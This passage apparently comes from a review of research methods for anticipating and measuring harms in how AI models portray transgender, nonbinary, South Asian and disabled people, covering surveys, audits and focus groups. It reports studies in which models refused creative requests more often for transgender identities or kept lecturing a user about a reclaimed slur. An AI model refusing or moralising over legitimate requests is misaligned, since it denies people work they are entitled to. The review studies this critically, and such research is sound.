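None of the three surveys of transgender and nonbinary people included a question about what the community would lose if a model did not exist or could not depict them. The 2025 survey came closest with its questions about positive experiences, but Ungless and colleagues did not analyse those answers in their paper. The surveys therefore leave developers without this evidence when they must choose between an imperfect portrayal and none.

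### Stories, and harms written by machines

A tick next to "education" doesn't show who would do what to whom, so some researchers ask people to write a story. Kieslich and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news. In scenario writing, people describe a future that could plausibly develop from the present. They don't try to predict what will happen, which those who use the method consider impossible. A good scenario also shows how the people and organisations in it affect one another.

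A scenario about portrayal would have to connect a picture to a consequence. For example, a teacher might look for an image of a transgender woman for a lesson and get one that sexualises her, and a pupil in the class might then keep quiet about their own identity. Other people can point to an implausible step in the story, which they can't do with a severity rating of 4. But stories take time to write, favour people who write easily, and can't be added up.

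A language model can also write scenarios of harm. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) includes a prompt for a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, with characters who have motives and goals. The model must not offer solutions or end with a lesson. It must also depict negative impacts, so it cannot answer that there would be none.

AHA! applies the same idea to planned AI products. According to *RiskLens* (2026), it uses language models to generate examples of how a given system might harm different kinds of people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes these examples as vignettes and places AHA! among tools that help AI practitioners reflect on risks. The examples are therefore meant for the people who build a system rather than the people it might depict.

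Such tools make it easy to produce long lists of harms. *Farsight* (2024) presents a similar tool, which also retrieves news of past incidents. In its evaluation, 42 participants listed 895 distinct harms, some of which they thought of themselves and others they selected from the tool's output. Three raters then scored each harm on four-point scales. They rated the likelihood of an email summariser leaking text from another user's messages as 3, 1 and 2. A long list of harms is of limited use if raters can't agree on which ones are likely.

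A tool's designer also decides what answers it can produce. In a prompt from *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), GPT-4.1 has to state one risk in under ten words and assign it to one of six categories. The prompt sensibly requires detail and rules out "creates bias in the system" as too vague. But none of the categories is specifically about portrayal, so stereotyping and erasure would have to go under discrimination, hate speech and exclusion.

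The training text that makes a language model's portrayals of a group unreliable also shapes its list of who could be harmed, so the model may well leave out nonbinary people. Harms listed by a model could still serve as a developer's first draft, or as examples that questionnaire respondents can click to see, but they are not evidence of what a community expects.

### Whether the foreseen harms appear

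Misgendering was respondents' most consistent worry in 2021, and Dev and colleagues tested for it in BERT, a widely used language model at the time. They wrote pairs of sentences about a named person, using 919 names not strongly associated with men or women. The first sentence included a pronoun, as in a person going to the hospital for "their" appointment, and BERT had to fill in a missing pronoun at the start of the second. It chose "he" after "his" 86% of the time and "she" after "her" 79% of the time, but "they" after "their" only 52% of the time. It never chose "xe" or "ze", newer pronouns missing from its vocabulary. At least one model of the period therefore misgendered people as respondents had feared, even when the text made the right pronoun clear.

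The 2023 image audit is less directly tied to respondents' concerns, because Ungless and colleagues chose its measures from research on dehumanisation and from their own informal trials. They inserted gender terms into ten templates, half of them neutral and half taken from real captions, such as one about a person at a corporate event. They gave the resulting 231 prompts to DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

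The audit found excess nudity in images for trans and Two-spirit terms. It also found flags in 18% of images for "queer", significantly more often than for unmarked terms such as "a woman", and in 12% of images for trans terms. Text or symbols appeared in 28% of images for nonbinary terms, but the difference from unmarked terms was only just significant, and the study made many comparisons.

The researchers also had annotators rate realism on a four-point scale, because cartoonish pictures might lead people to believe that these identities aren't real. Two-spirit images averaged 2.2, and images for unmarked terms averaged 2.7. Two annotators labelled the same batch of 100 images and agreed well overall, but they agreed least on whether they could see a flag.

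One foreseen harm did appear almost exactly as described. In an interview after the survey, one person feared that models would show Indigenous people in religious dress and not as "normal". All three models tended to render "Two-spirit" as a pair of people in something like traditional Indigenous clothing. The pairing apparently came from a literal reading of "two".

For the 2025 test, which covered text, Ungless and colleagues took 36 creative requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, including one for a story about a man who wore dental braces for 20 years. They replaced the character in each request with each of 27 identity phrases, which gave 972 prompts. (The main text mentions 36 identities, but the appendix lists 27 phrases and 36 templates.) They ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OLMo 2, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the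 replies for seven behaviours.

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusing the request | Significantly more often for transgender identities in GPT-3.5 only |
| Focusing on bad experiences tied to gender | Significantly more often for transgender and nonbinary identities in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Presenting someone as inspiring because of their identity | Significantly more often in GPT-3.5 and OLMo 2 |
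| Focusing on gender transition | At most about 20% of replies for transgender identities, highest in the two Gemini models |
| Focusing on gender identity | Over 10% of replies for transgender and nonbinary identities in every model |
| Mentioning body size | Almost no fat transgender or nonbinary characters; no comparison with cisgender characters |
| Mentioning race or ethnicity | No usable result, because the checker counted elves and orcs |

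Some of the respondents' fears proved more accurate than others. Several had feared that models would refuse to discuss transgender people and so mark them as taboo, but only one model in five refused significantly more often. Stories that focus on suffering were far more widespread. However, the researchers had met refusals earlier when they tried the public Gemini and ChatGPT apps, which may have safeguards that the underlying models lack. They also tested only creative writing, so models might respond differently to questions about hormones or surgery, and they did not test for unsafe medical advice.

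Annotators from the research team validated the automatic checking on only about 20 replies for each combination of model and behaviour, around 2% of the data. Gemini 1.5 Pro was used to check its own replies as well as those of the other models. Ungless and colleagues call the exercise a "toy example" and make no claim about which model is safest.

Reading the models' replies turned up some of the oddest results. GPT-3.5 turned a "demiman", someone who identifies partly as a man, into a character who was half human and half machine. It sent a Two-Spirit character with crooked teeth to the village healer. The Gemini models used the word "chrysalis" only in stories about transgender and nonbinary people, for a dance routine, a lingerie shop and an alien planet. A survey respondent could hardly have foreseen this use of "chrysalis", and a reader who saw only one of the stories would have had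 no reason to object to the word.

Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates apply only to older systems. The 2026 BBC Wales test used newer tools but concerned a different group, so it doesn't show whether current models still portray transgender characters as disproportionately miserable.

Tests of output also can't capture what people do with a model, which was a major concern in 2023, but usage logs give some indication. Ungless and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for words connected with transgender and nonbinary people. Using a rough automatic method, they estimated that about 20% of the matching prompts were malicious or sexually explicit. Their search terms included a slur, which will have raised the figure. Still, the deliberate abuse that respondents foresaw was clearly happening.

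Fear of a system that recognises transgender people led Ungless and colleagues to release their labelled images only on request, because the images could help someone train such a system.

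## Survey questions about what a model should do

Developers can learn from a list of harms what a model should avoid, but often not what it should do instead. Suppose people complain that a model associates certain jobs with men. As Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out, one developer might want the model to match real employment figures without exaggerating them, while another might want it to make no connection between gender and jobs. No model could meet both goals, although either could be a response to the complaint.

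Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues doubt that treating all groups alike is a safe default. People tend to remember whatever confirms their beliefs, so the same amount of negative content probably does more damage to a group that already suffers from stereotypes. In 2025 Ungless and colleagues likewise wanted models to handle transgender and nonbinary topics in the most appropriate way, regardless of how they handle other topics. In both 2023 and 2025, they asked their survey respondents what counts as appropriate.

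### Seven fixes for image generators

Ungless and colleagues asked 35 respondents about harms in 2023, then showed them seven ways a text-to-image model could handle requests that mention a transgender or nonbinary identity. They based these options on methods existing models used and on informal conversations with colleagues and members of the community. Respondents rated each option from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 7 (extremely satisfied), with 4 as neutral, and could add comments.

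| Option | Mean | Most common rating | Respondents' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model on more images of transgender and nonbinary people | 5.3 | 7 | Representative images are hard to collect, and collecting them may be risky |
| Change nothing | 3.5 | 3 | Stereotyping would continue |
| Add a warning that the image might be offensive | 3.0 | 2 | Implies that being transgender is offensive; acceptable for now |
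| Ignore the identity terms, but add a flag, pin or symbol | 2.8 | 1 | A "cop out" that singles people out; identity need not depend on looks |
| Ignore the identity terms, and explain this in a warning | 2.7 | 1 | Still erasure, but better than ignoring them silently |
| Ignore all gender terms, including "woman" and "man" | 2.5 | 1 | The model might default to one gender |
| Ignore the identity terms silently | 2.0 | 1 | Erasure; queer slang is hard to keep up with |

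If a model ignores the identity terms, a request for a transgender woman at a corporate event produces a woman at a corporate event. A developer working only from a list of harms could easily have chosen this option, since it would probably have removed most of the excess nudity that the researchers found in their audit. But it was the least popular option, and no respondent was clearly satisfied with it.

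On average, respondents rated "change nothing", which meant keeping the flawed pictures of 2022, above all the quick fixes but below more training images. With only 35 respondents, the smaller gaps between options mean little. Even the favourite had critics, some of whom worried about the safety of people whose photographs ended up in a labelled collection.

Ratings of the offensiveness warning averaged 3.0 but had two peaks, one at 2 and another among people who were slightly satisfied. To illustrate with invented proportions, if two thirds of respondents chose 2 and one third chose 5, the mean would be exactly 3.0, although nobody chose 3. Some respondents felt strongly that a warning on every such picture would insult them, while others would accept one until there was something better. A developer who saw only the mean might conclude that most people mildly disliked the idea, and would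 miss both views.

The researchers also invited respondents to propose their own solutions, and 22 did. Many repeated the call for more representative training images. Others wanted transgender and nonbinary people to help develop the models, and two suggested using feedback from these groups directly in training. One thought a solution might require "fixing society generally". The newest idea was to let users adjust a picture after the model produced it, for example by changing a person's gender presentation or adding a pin.

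Later researchers have built systems that give users some control of this kind. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user of an image generator chooses how often different groups should appear. A language model then turns a request for a doctor into separate prompts for doctors with light, medium and dark skin, in the chosen proportions. But someone still has to choose a default for users who express no preference. In the experiments, the default usually matched the global population, or gave each group an equal share where no statistics applied.

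### Reclaimed slurs

A group reclaims a slur when its members use the word among themselves, often out of solidarity or pride. Safeguards can make this difficult. Ungless and colleagues found a real conversation in which a user said they had been taking oestrogen for six months and did not mind a particular slur for transgender people, but the model kept reminding them that the word was derogatory.

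In the second part of the 2025 survey, which 104 people completed, the researchers asked how a model should respond when a user's message contains a slur. Respondents judged five possible responses twice, once for messages where the user had obviously reclaimed the word and once for messages where this was unclear. The table shows how many thought the model "probably" or "definitely" should respond in each way.

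| Response | Reclaimed use clear | Reclaimed use unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 33 | 65 |
| Criticise the user's language, repeating the slur | 37 | 61 |
| Criticise the user's language without repeating the slur | 51 | 81 |
| Answer as if the user had written a neutral term | 74 | 63 |
| Answer, repeating the slur where relevant | 69 | 27 |

(The full set of published answers behind the figure of 63 adds up to 110 people instead of 104, so at least one of those counts must be wrong.)

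Respondents could approve of more than one model response. When the reclaimed use was clear, 74 approved of a neutral substitute and 69 approved of repeating the slur, so at least 39 approved of both. The counts show what respondents would accept, which may differ from what they would choose.

When the intent behind a user's slur was unclear, most of the 104 respondents did not want a model to simply adopt the word, but 61 would let it repeat the word in order to criticise it. Ungless and colleagues' conclusion that most respondents did not want a model to repeat slurs in such cases is therefore too broad. Respondents generally agreed that a model should not introduce slurs unprompted. They split evenly over whether it should never produce a reclaimed slur, whatever the context.

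The 2023 survey didn't ask about refusals, but the researchers thought that respondents would probably have rejected them, given how often they objected to erasure. In the survey two years later, however, 65 of 104 respondents approved of a refusal when the intent behind a slur was unclear. The results don't contradict each other, because the surveys had different respondents and concerned different kinds of request, but they suggest that a preference about pictures may not carry over to slurs.

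Context also mattered to the 33 gender-diverse people in the United States whom Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) surveyed for *MisgenderMender*. More than three quarters wanted software to detect misgendering automatically. About two thirds wanted it to correct misgendering in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted this for social media. Some thought that editing people's posts would violate free speech, and others feared that it would make hostile people look like allies. Some wanted deliberate misgendering hidden and other misgendering corrected. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a task in which software detects misgendering in both social media posts and AI-generated text, but corrects it only in AI-generated text.

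A rule that depends on intent works only if someone can recognise the intent. The survey researchers told respondents whether the intent was clear. Annotators in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) judged whether posts containing slurs were harmful. They agreed in 83% of cases when they took the writer to be a member of the group, and in 69.5% when they took the writer to be an outsider.

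In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement. They recruited 21 people from three communities (LGBTQIA+ people, Black people and women) to annotate 100 online texts for each of three slurs. The annotators' agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Knowing whether the writer belonged to the group hardly raised it. Agreement on whether to report a text as hate speech was 0.18 for writers from the group and 0.15 for outsiders.

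These annotators had no training for the task, so some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the questions. But Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of them, and the interviews suggested that personal history also contributed. If members of a community can't agree on whether a post is hateful, a developer will struggle to build a model that applies the survey's distinction reliably.

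### Polarised questions

Ungless and colleagues next asked how a model should handle four disputed topics. For each one, respondents chose a single approach from four.

| Topic | Refuse to engage | Both sides, taking neither | Both sides, endorsing the pro-transgender side | Pro-transgender side only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using bathrooms that match one's gender identity | 4 | 21 | 50 | 29 |
| Competing in the sports category that matches it | 6 | 27 | 54 | 17 |
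| Access to gender-affirming medical care under 18 | 6 | 23 | 48 | 27 |
| Whether more people identify as transgender or nonbinary because of greater awareness or a fad | 6 | 20 | 46 | 32 |

Between 66 and 81 respondents, depending on the topic, wanted the model to present both sides in some form, and between 71 and 79 wanted it to support the pro-transgender side. Either result could truthfully be called the majority view, but reporting only one would be misleading.

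The survey partly supports *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, which studied how two language models answered real questions about trans identity from Quora. Its researchers interpreted the answers using their own knowledge of the trans community, and they recommend against an "all sides" approach because it validates transphobia. Few survey respondents wanted neutrality either, but even fewer wanted the model to leave out the opposing view, except on bathrooms, medical care and the supposed fad. On sport, only 17 of the 104 respondents wanted it left out. The survey did not present respondents with developers' own reasons for neutrality.

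The wording of the options may also have affected the answers. The examples for both supportive approaches began by saying there was no evidence for the opposing belief, and one then called that belief "regressive". Some respondents may have thought the evidence on sport was mixed but still supported inclusion as a matter of fairness, a position that none of the four options quite fitted.

### Harm in one output and harm across many

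The remaining questions were about how often a model should do something. They reflect Ungless and colleagues' distinction between two types of harm. A pointwise harm is visible in a single output, such as a reply containing hate speech, and is unacceptable in any amount. A distributional harm is visible only in the pattern across many outputs. For example, one story about a thin transgender character does no harm, but a model contributes to erasure if it almost never writes about fat transgender characters.

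*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) makes the same distinction but calls the pointwise kind "instance harm." The phrase "he was a doctor" is harmless by itself, but a model that makes most doctors male when the context leaves their gender open may cause distributional harm. The paper's example of an instance harm is a slur, but most respondents to the 2025 survey would accept a slur in a reply to someone who had clearly reclaimed it. To judge such a reply, a developer would have to check the user's message as well as the model's output.

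For distributional harms, the developer has to decide which pattern is acceptable. Ungless and colleagues asked how often a model should include transgender and nonbinary people in creative writing when the user hasn't mentioned them, as in a request for ten video game characters. Of the 104 respondents, 80 wanted the model to include them at their rate in the population, 22 at a higher rate and 2 at a lower rate.

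A single list of characters can't show whether a model meets this standard. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the population is transgender or nonbinary. A model that drew characters at random from that population would include no transgender or nonbinary characters in about 90% of lists of ten (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Among 300 characters, the chance of finding none falls to about 5%. A user who asked for one list would have no grounds for complaint, but a developer who checked 300 characters and found none would have good reason to suspect erasure. The developer would also have to decide which population to use, because a model with users in many countries could match only one set of figures at a time.

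The researchers then asked how often stories about transgender and nonbinary people should mention discrimination, poverty or homelessness, compared with stories about other people. Forty-seven respondents chose equal rates, 41 higher and 16 lower.

On the question about inclusion, the realistic answer was "equal", because it meant matching the population, which the survey gave as a reason for choosing it. On the question about marginalisation, it was "higher", because transgender and nonbinary people face more discrimination and poverty than others. At least 39 of the 80 people who chose the realistic option on the first question did not choose it on the second. They may have wanted realistic numbers of characters but happier lives for them. Some may have thought that "equal" sounded fair.

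Finally, the researchers asked how often a character's gender transition should be the explicit focus of a story, with seven answers from "never" to "always". Of the 104 respondents, 59 chose "less than half the time", and only 5 wanted it more than half the time. All five language models in the 2025 test made transition the focus well under half the time. However, a limit of one half is easy to meet, since a model that never wrote about transition would meet it too. Ungless and colleagues warn that even the rates in that test might present transgender people as fundamentally different from others.

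Comparing groups is useful for some of these harms but not all. If a model refuses to write about transgender characters more often than about cisgender ones, the difference is a sign of a problem. But stories about cisgender characters should almost never be about transition, so a developer can't use that rate as a target for stories about transgender characters.

### How much the counts can show

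The 80 people who wanted population rates made up 77% of the 104 respondents. If the respondents were a random sample of transgender and nonbinary people, the 95% confidence interval for that share, calculated with Wilson's method, would be about 68% to 84%, so even the lower end would be a clear majority.

The result for marginalisation is much less certain, with no clear preference between equal and higher rates. Equal rates led by 47 people to 41, or about 6 percentage points, but the margin of error on that lead is about 18 points in either direction. The community as a whole could favour equal rates by as much as 23 points or higher rates by as much as 12.

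One answer's lead over another is less certain than either answer's share, because a respondent who switches between the two changes both shares. In Pew Research Center's example of a poll with about 160 people from a minority group, the margin of error is 8 points for each candidate's share but 16 points for the difference between two candidates.

All of these calculations assume a random sample, but here a recruiter filled quotas with volunteers. According to PBS's *your guide to understanding polls*, pollsters may give no margin of error for opt-in polls because the participants may not resemble the wider population. The interval of 68% to 84% accounts only for chance variation in drawing the sample, so the true figure could lie outside it if the volunteers differed from other transgender and nonbinary people.

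### What the questions left out

In both surveys the researchers chose the options. For the 2025 survey, they took the model responses to slurs and polarised topics mainly from what they had seen Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot do, and picked ones they expected to be controversial within the community. This is a sensible way to find disagreements, but it means the survey probably exaggerates how much the community disagrees about language models in general.

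Survey options based on what models already do may leave out what people want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses to everyday requests. They had selected most of the responses to reflect different values. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models.

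The models' English responses covered only 41% of the preferences that people had expressed. When a model produced four responses to the same request, at least one reflected traditional values 15% of the time on average. This rose to 60% when Zhang and colleagues told the model to write four responses that represented diverse values. The participants came from the general public, so the figures don't describe any one affected group. But any survey that takes its options from existing models could also leave out responses that people would prefer.

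The surveys of transgender and nonbinary people also had gaps of this kind. None of the five options for how a model should respond to slurs let it ask what the user meant. In 2023, one of four people whom Ungless and colleagues interviewed after the survey thought that nobody should use image generators, which was not among the seven options. Comment boxes only partly solve this problem. Respondents used them to suggest adjustable pictures, but the other respondents never rated the idea, so its popularity is unknown. The researchers also suspect that respondents who knew about AI limited themselves to solutions that seemed technically possible.

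The survey also listed no drawbacks for any option. Almost anyone who wants better pictures will approve of more training images if these have no drawbacks. Respondents raised the risks themselves, but the survey did not ask whether they would accept a labelled collection of photographs of transgender people in return for more accurate portrayals.

The slur questions involved a similar trade-off. A model that accepts every user's claim to have reclaimed a slur will sometimes help a hostile user who is lying, while one that doubts such claims will lecture transgender people about their own language. Respondents wanted leniency in clear cases and caution in unclear ones, but the researchers did not ask them which mistake would be worse.

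People also had to judge most of these options from a description. The exception was "change nothing", which 28 of the 35 respondents in 2023 knew from having tried an image generator. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants instead read what ChatGPT had written about a nonbinary person, a woman, a man and "a person". Transgender and nonbinary participants often found the text about the nonbinary person condescending or stereotypical. Some liked the neutrality of the text about "a person", while others thought it overlooked the complexity of nonbinary lives.

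Respondents to the 2023 survey gave ignoring all gender terms a mean rating of only 2.5. The comparison is loose, because ignoring a word the user typed is different from answering a neutral request. Still, some people who dislike the idea of neutral output may not mind the output itself.

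## Interviews and focus groups built around model output

A questionnaire can record that someone dislikes a picture, but it rarely shows why. Researchers can show the picture in an interview or a focus group (a moderated discussion among several people) and ask what is wrong with it. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) gave an image generator the prompt "Heer Ranjha", the lovers in a famous folk tale from rural Punjab. The pictures left out Heer, the woman, and showed a man whom a Pakistani participant described as a stereotypical north Indian monarch, although Ranjha came from a farming family. Someone who didn't know the story might have missed the mistake, and could not have written a survey question about it.

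### Two discussions and a survey

Qadri and colleagues studied how image generators portray the cultures of Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. They emailed academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own contacts, and 219 people replied. They excluded spam, people who knew a country only as tourists, and employees of major technology companies. Of the 52 they invited, 36 took part: 15 with knowledge of Pakistan, 13 of India and 8 of Bangladesh. Nearly half were academics, and another quarter worked in fields such as museums and the arts. All spoke English, and the researchers suspect that most were urban and upper class.

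Each participant joined two 90-minute online focus groups with people who knew the same country. In the first, participants described good and bad portrayals of their culture in the media and discussed how they would judge AI-generated ones. The researchers also showed them sample images of Western and South Asian subjects. Seeing recognisable imitations of Monet and Picasso made participants more frustrated when the models later failed to imitate Sadequain, a famous Pakistani painter.

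Participants then filled in a survey. They proposed five prompts, such as people playing cricket in the streets of Balochistan, and explained why each one mattered to them and what they hoped to learn from it. They also named up to five festivals, landmarks, artists, historical figures or stories that would make good tests.

The researchers wrote 120 prompts from these suggestions. They ran each prompt on two of four models and kept the first two images from each model, which gave four images per prompt. They reworded prompts that failed for reasons unrelated to culture. For example, "A day in Lahore" might produce pictures of daylight, so they used "People spending their day in Lahore". The rewording saved participants' time but hid some failures that an ordinary user would run into.

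The second focus group met three weeks after the first. Participants each wrote comments on the images for four or five prompts based on their own suggestions, noting what the models had done well and badly. Then they discussed the images together. With 36 participants and 120 prompts, each prompt must have received comments from fewer than two people on average, so Qadri and colleagues don't present the study as a systematic test of the models, which all date from 2023 or earlier.

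### What outsiders miss

Some images failed to show the subject at all, or showed something vaguely "Eastern" instead. Buildings from the Mughal empire, which ruled much of South Asia, looked Ottoman, Middle Eastern or East Asian. Bangladesh's national mosque appeared as a generic mosque with a green dome. Participants expected strict accuracy for landmarks and historical figures, which have a standard appearance, but not for something like a South Asian family, which can look many different ways.

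Other images replaced one culture with a more dominant one. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced Western-looking churches, and children eating street food in the Indian city of Varanasi were often white. An outsider could probably spot that. But Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants also saw Indian culture where the models should have shown their own:

- Images for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text.
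- Men in images of the Bangladesh Liberation War wore turbans, and one participant thought they looked like Indian soldiers.
- "Deshi", a spelling that refers specifically to Bangladeshis, produced people who looked as if they came from Rajasthan, in India.

The same thing happened within India. "Indian food" produced only north Indian dishes, and "Indian cultural dancers" produced mainly upper-caste forms of dance.

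A third group of images repeated stereotypes. A prompt about Peshawar produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and one participant noted the absence of the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. An academic from the Dalit community, which is at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, reviewed images of a Dalit person's daily life. The images showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs or dances. When the prompt described a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the model produced an upper-caste celebration.

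Participants felt that outside researchers and paid annotators would not know enough to notice many of these errors. Who counts as an outsider depends on the picture. The Indian groups raised the "Indian-ness" of the images less forcefully than the Pakistani and Bangladeshi groups did. Among Indian participants, only those from an oppressed caste described the Dalit stereotypes in detail. A developer who hired one Indian annotator to check pictures of South Asia could therefore miss much of what the study found.

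The order of the sessions may have affected the results. People who have just discussed bad portrayals in films and news are likely to look for the same faults in generated images, which would make it less surprising that their complaints about the two matched so well. But the order doesn't explain the wrong script on Language Day, which anyone who reads Bengali could check.

Some objections applied to a whole set of images. Participants objected that nearly every Muslim woman wore a headscarf, whatever the prompt, though they had no complaint about headscarves in a picture of Eid, a religious festival. This is a distributional harm, and four images per prompt are enough to suggest it but too few to measure it.

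### When "offensive" is the wrong word

Researchers can also learn from conversation that they are asking about the wrong quality. For *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 online focus groups in which 56 disabled people tried a chatbot, a version of Google's LaMDA language model. The researchers wrote six opening prompts, such as a request for a story about a person with disabilities doing their job, and used three in each group. The moderator typed in the opening prompt and asked for reactions. Participants then took turns leading the conversation, and the group decided together what to type next.

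The prompts didn't name a disability, and the chatbot most often wrote about characters in wheelchairs. Missing limbs were also common. One group asked about invisible disabilities and got a story about a girl with no arms or legs. Many characters were sad and lonely, or waited for a non-disabled person to rescue them. In one story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In another, a man with no legs was tired of being laughed at, became a successful comedian and bought two new legs.

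Participants recognised much of this as "inspiration porn", a term disabled people use for stories that treat them as objects of inspiration for a non-disabled audience. These stories may praise someone extravagantly for an ordinary task or centre on the kindness of a non-disabled helper. Readers unfamiliar with the term might have taken many of them as compliments.

The follow-up questions sometimes exposed a mistake that the first answer had left unclear. In one story, Tom sat in his wheelchair cheering while his friends played basketball. This could have been about one person who happened to be watching, but when the group asked why Tom couldn't play, the chatbot replied that it was because he was in a wheelchair. Participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball is a well-established sport, so the reply was plainly misinformation.

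Participants seldom called any of this offensive, describing it instead as, for example, unconstructive, simplistic or extreme. After the session, each participant completed a survey about another group's conversations, which included three questions from earlier research on whether a reply was toxic, hateful or insulting. Participants wanted to keep such terms for the worst cases but suggested 33 others, including "dehumanizing", "assumptive" and "violation of autonomy". A survey with only those three questions could have recorded many harmful stories as harmless.

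Low expectations of AI may also have led participants to judge the chatbot less harshly. One said it was easy to call the chatbot offensive, "but it's AI, you know?" Another thought a system trained on so much material should discuss disability better than a person. If both gave a reply the same mild rating, the first might be excusing a serious fault and the second reporting a small one, and a moderator can ask them which they meant.

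The sad stories came from a version of LaMDA, which Google announced in 2021. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how language models represent disability, found roughly the opposite problem. Models often replaced pain, suffering and depression with positive language, which would not satisfy the 2023 participants either. Many of them preferred positive stories, but they accepted negative ones that were realistic and did not blame the tragedy on disability itself.

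### Disagreement about a good picture

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed the output of text-to-image models. The models repeatedly reduced each disability to a stock figure. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 stereotypes that the 2024 participants identified, including unhappy-looking people in wheelchairs, medical settings, and scenes that resembled superhero or horror films. Some images got assistive equipment wrong, and some showed the equipment rather than the person. A few stereotypes, such as the disproportionate number of wheelchairs, were visible only across a set of images.

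The 2024 participants suggested that a model should return several quite different images for a single prompt. They also wanted the prompt to appear with the image, so viewers could see whether the user had asked for a wheelchair. But Mack describes tensions and trade-offs between participants' perspectives.

One such trade-off is how visible a disability should be. Jessica Smith, the Paralympic swimmer, wants pictures to include prostheses and wheelchairs without anyone having to ask. Several participants in the chatbot study complained that the model's answers covered only visible disabilities. Both wishes are reasonable, and a varied set of images could meet them. A single image can't, because a picture of someone with chronic pain or dyslexia may show nothing that a viewer would recognise as a disability, and adding a wheelchair to make it recognisable would misrepresent the person's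 disability.

People who use image generators often want a disabled person's disability to be visible. In the 2026 study, 103 people imagined needing images for a presentation about disabled people. Each rated ten images, and some then read a one-page lesson on disability stereotypes or saw AI-generated feedback on the images before rating them again. The lesson made people significantly less likely to use stereotyped images. Participants still wanted the people in the images to "look" disabled, and some were willing to accept a stereotype to get that look. In a study of ten people, some recognised a stereotype but struggled to write a prompt that removed it.

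Stereotypes are also hard to rule out because they are sometimes true of people. Participants in the chatbot study acknowledged that a familiar story may describe some disabled people's lives accurately and still confirm other people's prejudices. An unhappy wheelchair user, for example, may want a picture that shows them as unhappy.

### Ranking pictures and explaining the ranking

People can spot patterns in a model's output more easily when they see many images at once. For *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) generated 50 images per prompt with a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion and combined a ranking task with interviews.

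In the ranking task, 133 crowdworkers looked at 50 images the model had generated for "a front-facing photo of a person". Each worker chose 20 and arranged them in a diamond-shaped grid, with the images closest to what they had expected at the top and those furthest from it at the bottom. To measure how typical each image was of the model's output, the researchers used a program to turn it into a list of numbers, then averaged its cosine similarity to the other 49 images. These similarity scores ran from 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones.

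The most typical images differed from the ones workers had expected. The image that workers placed most often in the top two rows ranked only 40th of 50 for typicality, and they put the third most typical image in the bottom cell 39 times. Workers agreed more about the worst image than about the best. Even the favourite reached the top two rows only 19 times, so no single picture of "a person" from the model could have satisfied most of them.

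A ranking doesn't show the reasons behind it, so the researchers also interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Each filled in the grid for two prompts that matched their own gender or nationality and explained their choices. A participant from Bangladesh found no women among 50 images for "person from Bangladesh". The images for "woman from Bangladesh" seemed fairly accurate to the participant, but none looked like members of their Indigenous community, which they described by saying, "We're small but we're there."

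An Indian man who lived in a city was more forgiving. He thought it made sense for most images to look rural because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had expected one or two of the 50 to resemble him. That is far fewer than a proportional share, since roughly a third of Indians live in towns and cities. His interview shows that a person can understand the reason for a pattern and still feel left out by it, which a rating of "accurate" or "inaccurate" would not capture.

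The researchers used similarity scores to check some of what interviewees told them. A nonbinary participant said the model portrayed nonbinary people as "women-lite", and the scores supported this. Images of nonbinary people scored 0.64 to 0.78 when compared with images of women, and 0.38 to 0.46 when compared with images of men.

A Venezuelan participant complained that the women in the images all had the same nose, and Ghosh and colleagues' check of this was less convincing. They considered the complaint confirmed because the images scored 0.62 to 0.79 for similarity to one another. But images of "a person" had scored slightly higher, at 0.67 to 0.83, so the scores don't show that the Venezuelan women were unusually alike. The participant may well have been right about the noses, which are a small part of the picture and could have little effect on a score for the whole image.

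### What people hoped for

Ghosh and colleagues studied the gap between the images models produced and what people expected. In 2023, Ungless and colleagues used interviews to ask more openly how people wanted models to portray them, because they thought survey respondents might find this hard to put in writing. They invited six of their survey respondents, chosen for a range of identities, countries and opinions about the proposed fixes, and four accepted. The interviews began with some questions about identity. After that, the interviewer had no fixed list of questions and followed up on whatever the person said.

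Interviewees feared that models would mix masculine and feminine features inappropriately. Ungless and colleagues had noticed something similar in their image audit, where the images of transgender women often showed beards or other features usually regarded as masculine. Some transgender women do look like this, and the researchers did not want to call their appearance wrong, but a model that showed only such women would be a problem. The audit's annotation form had no question about these features, and they suggest adding one.

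The interviewees also had hopes for the technology. One imagined "gender affirmative" pictures, and another a persona that matched exactly what its user wanted. One was excited about "portraying queerness in ways that we haven't even thought of". They also wanted authentic portrayals of the full range of gender expression worldwide, including in the global south. These hopes require different things from a model, because one that faithfully reproduced existing photographs might provide authenticity but could not show new ways of being queer.

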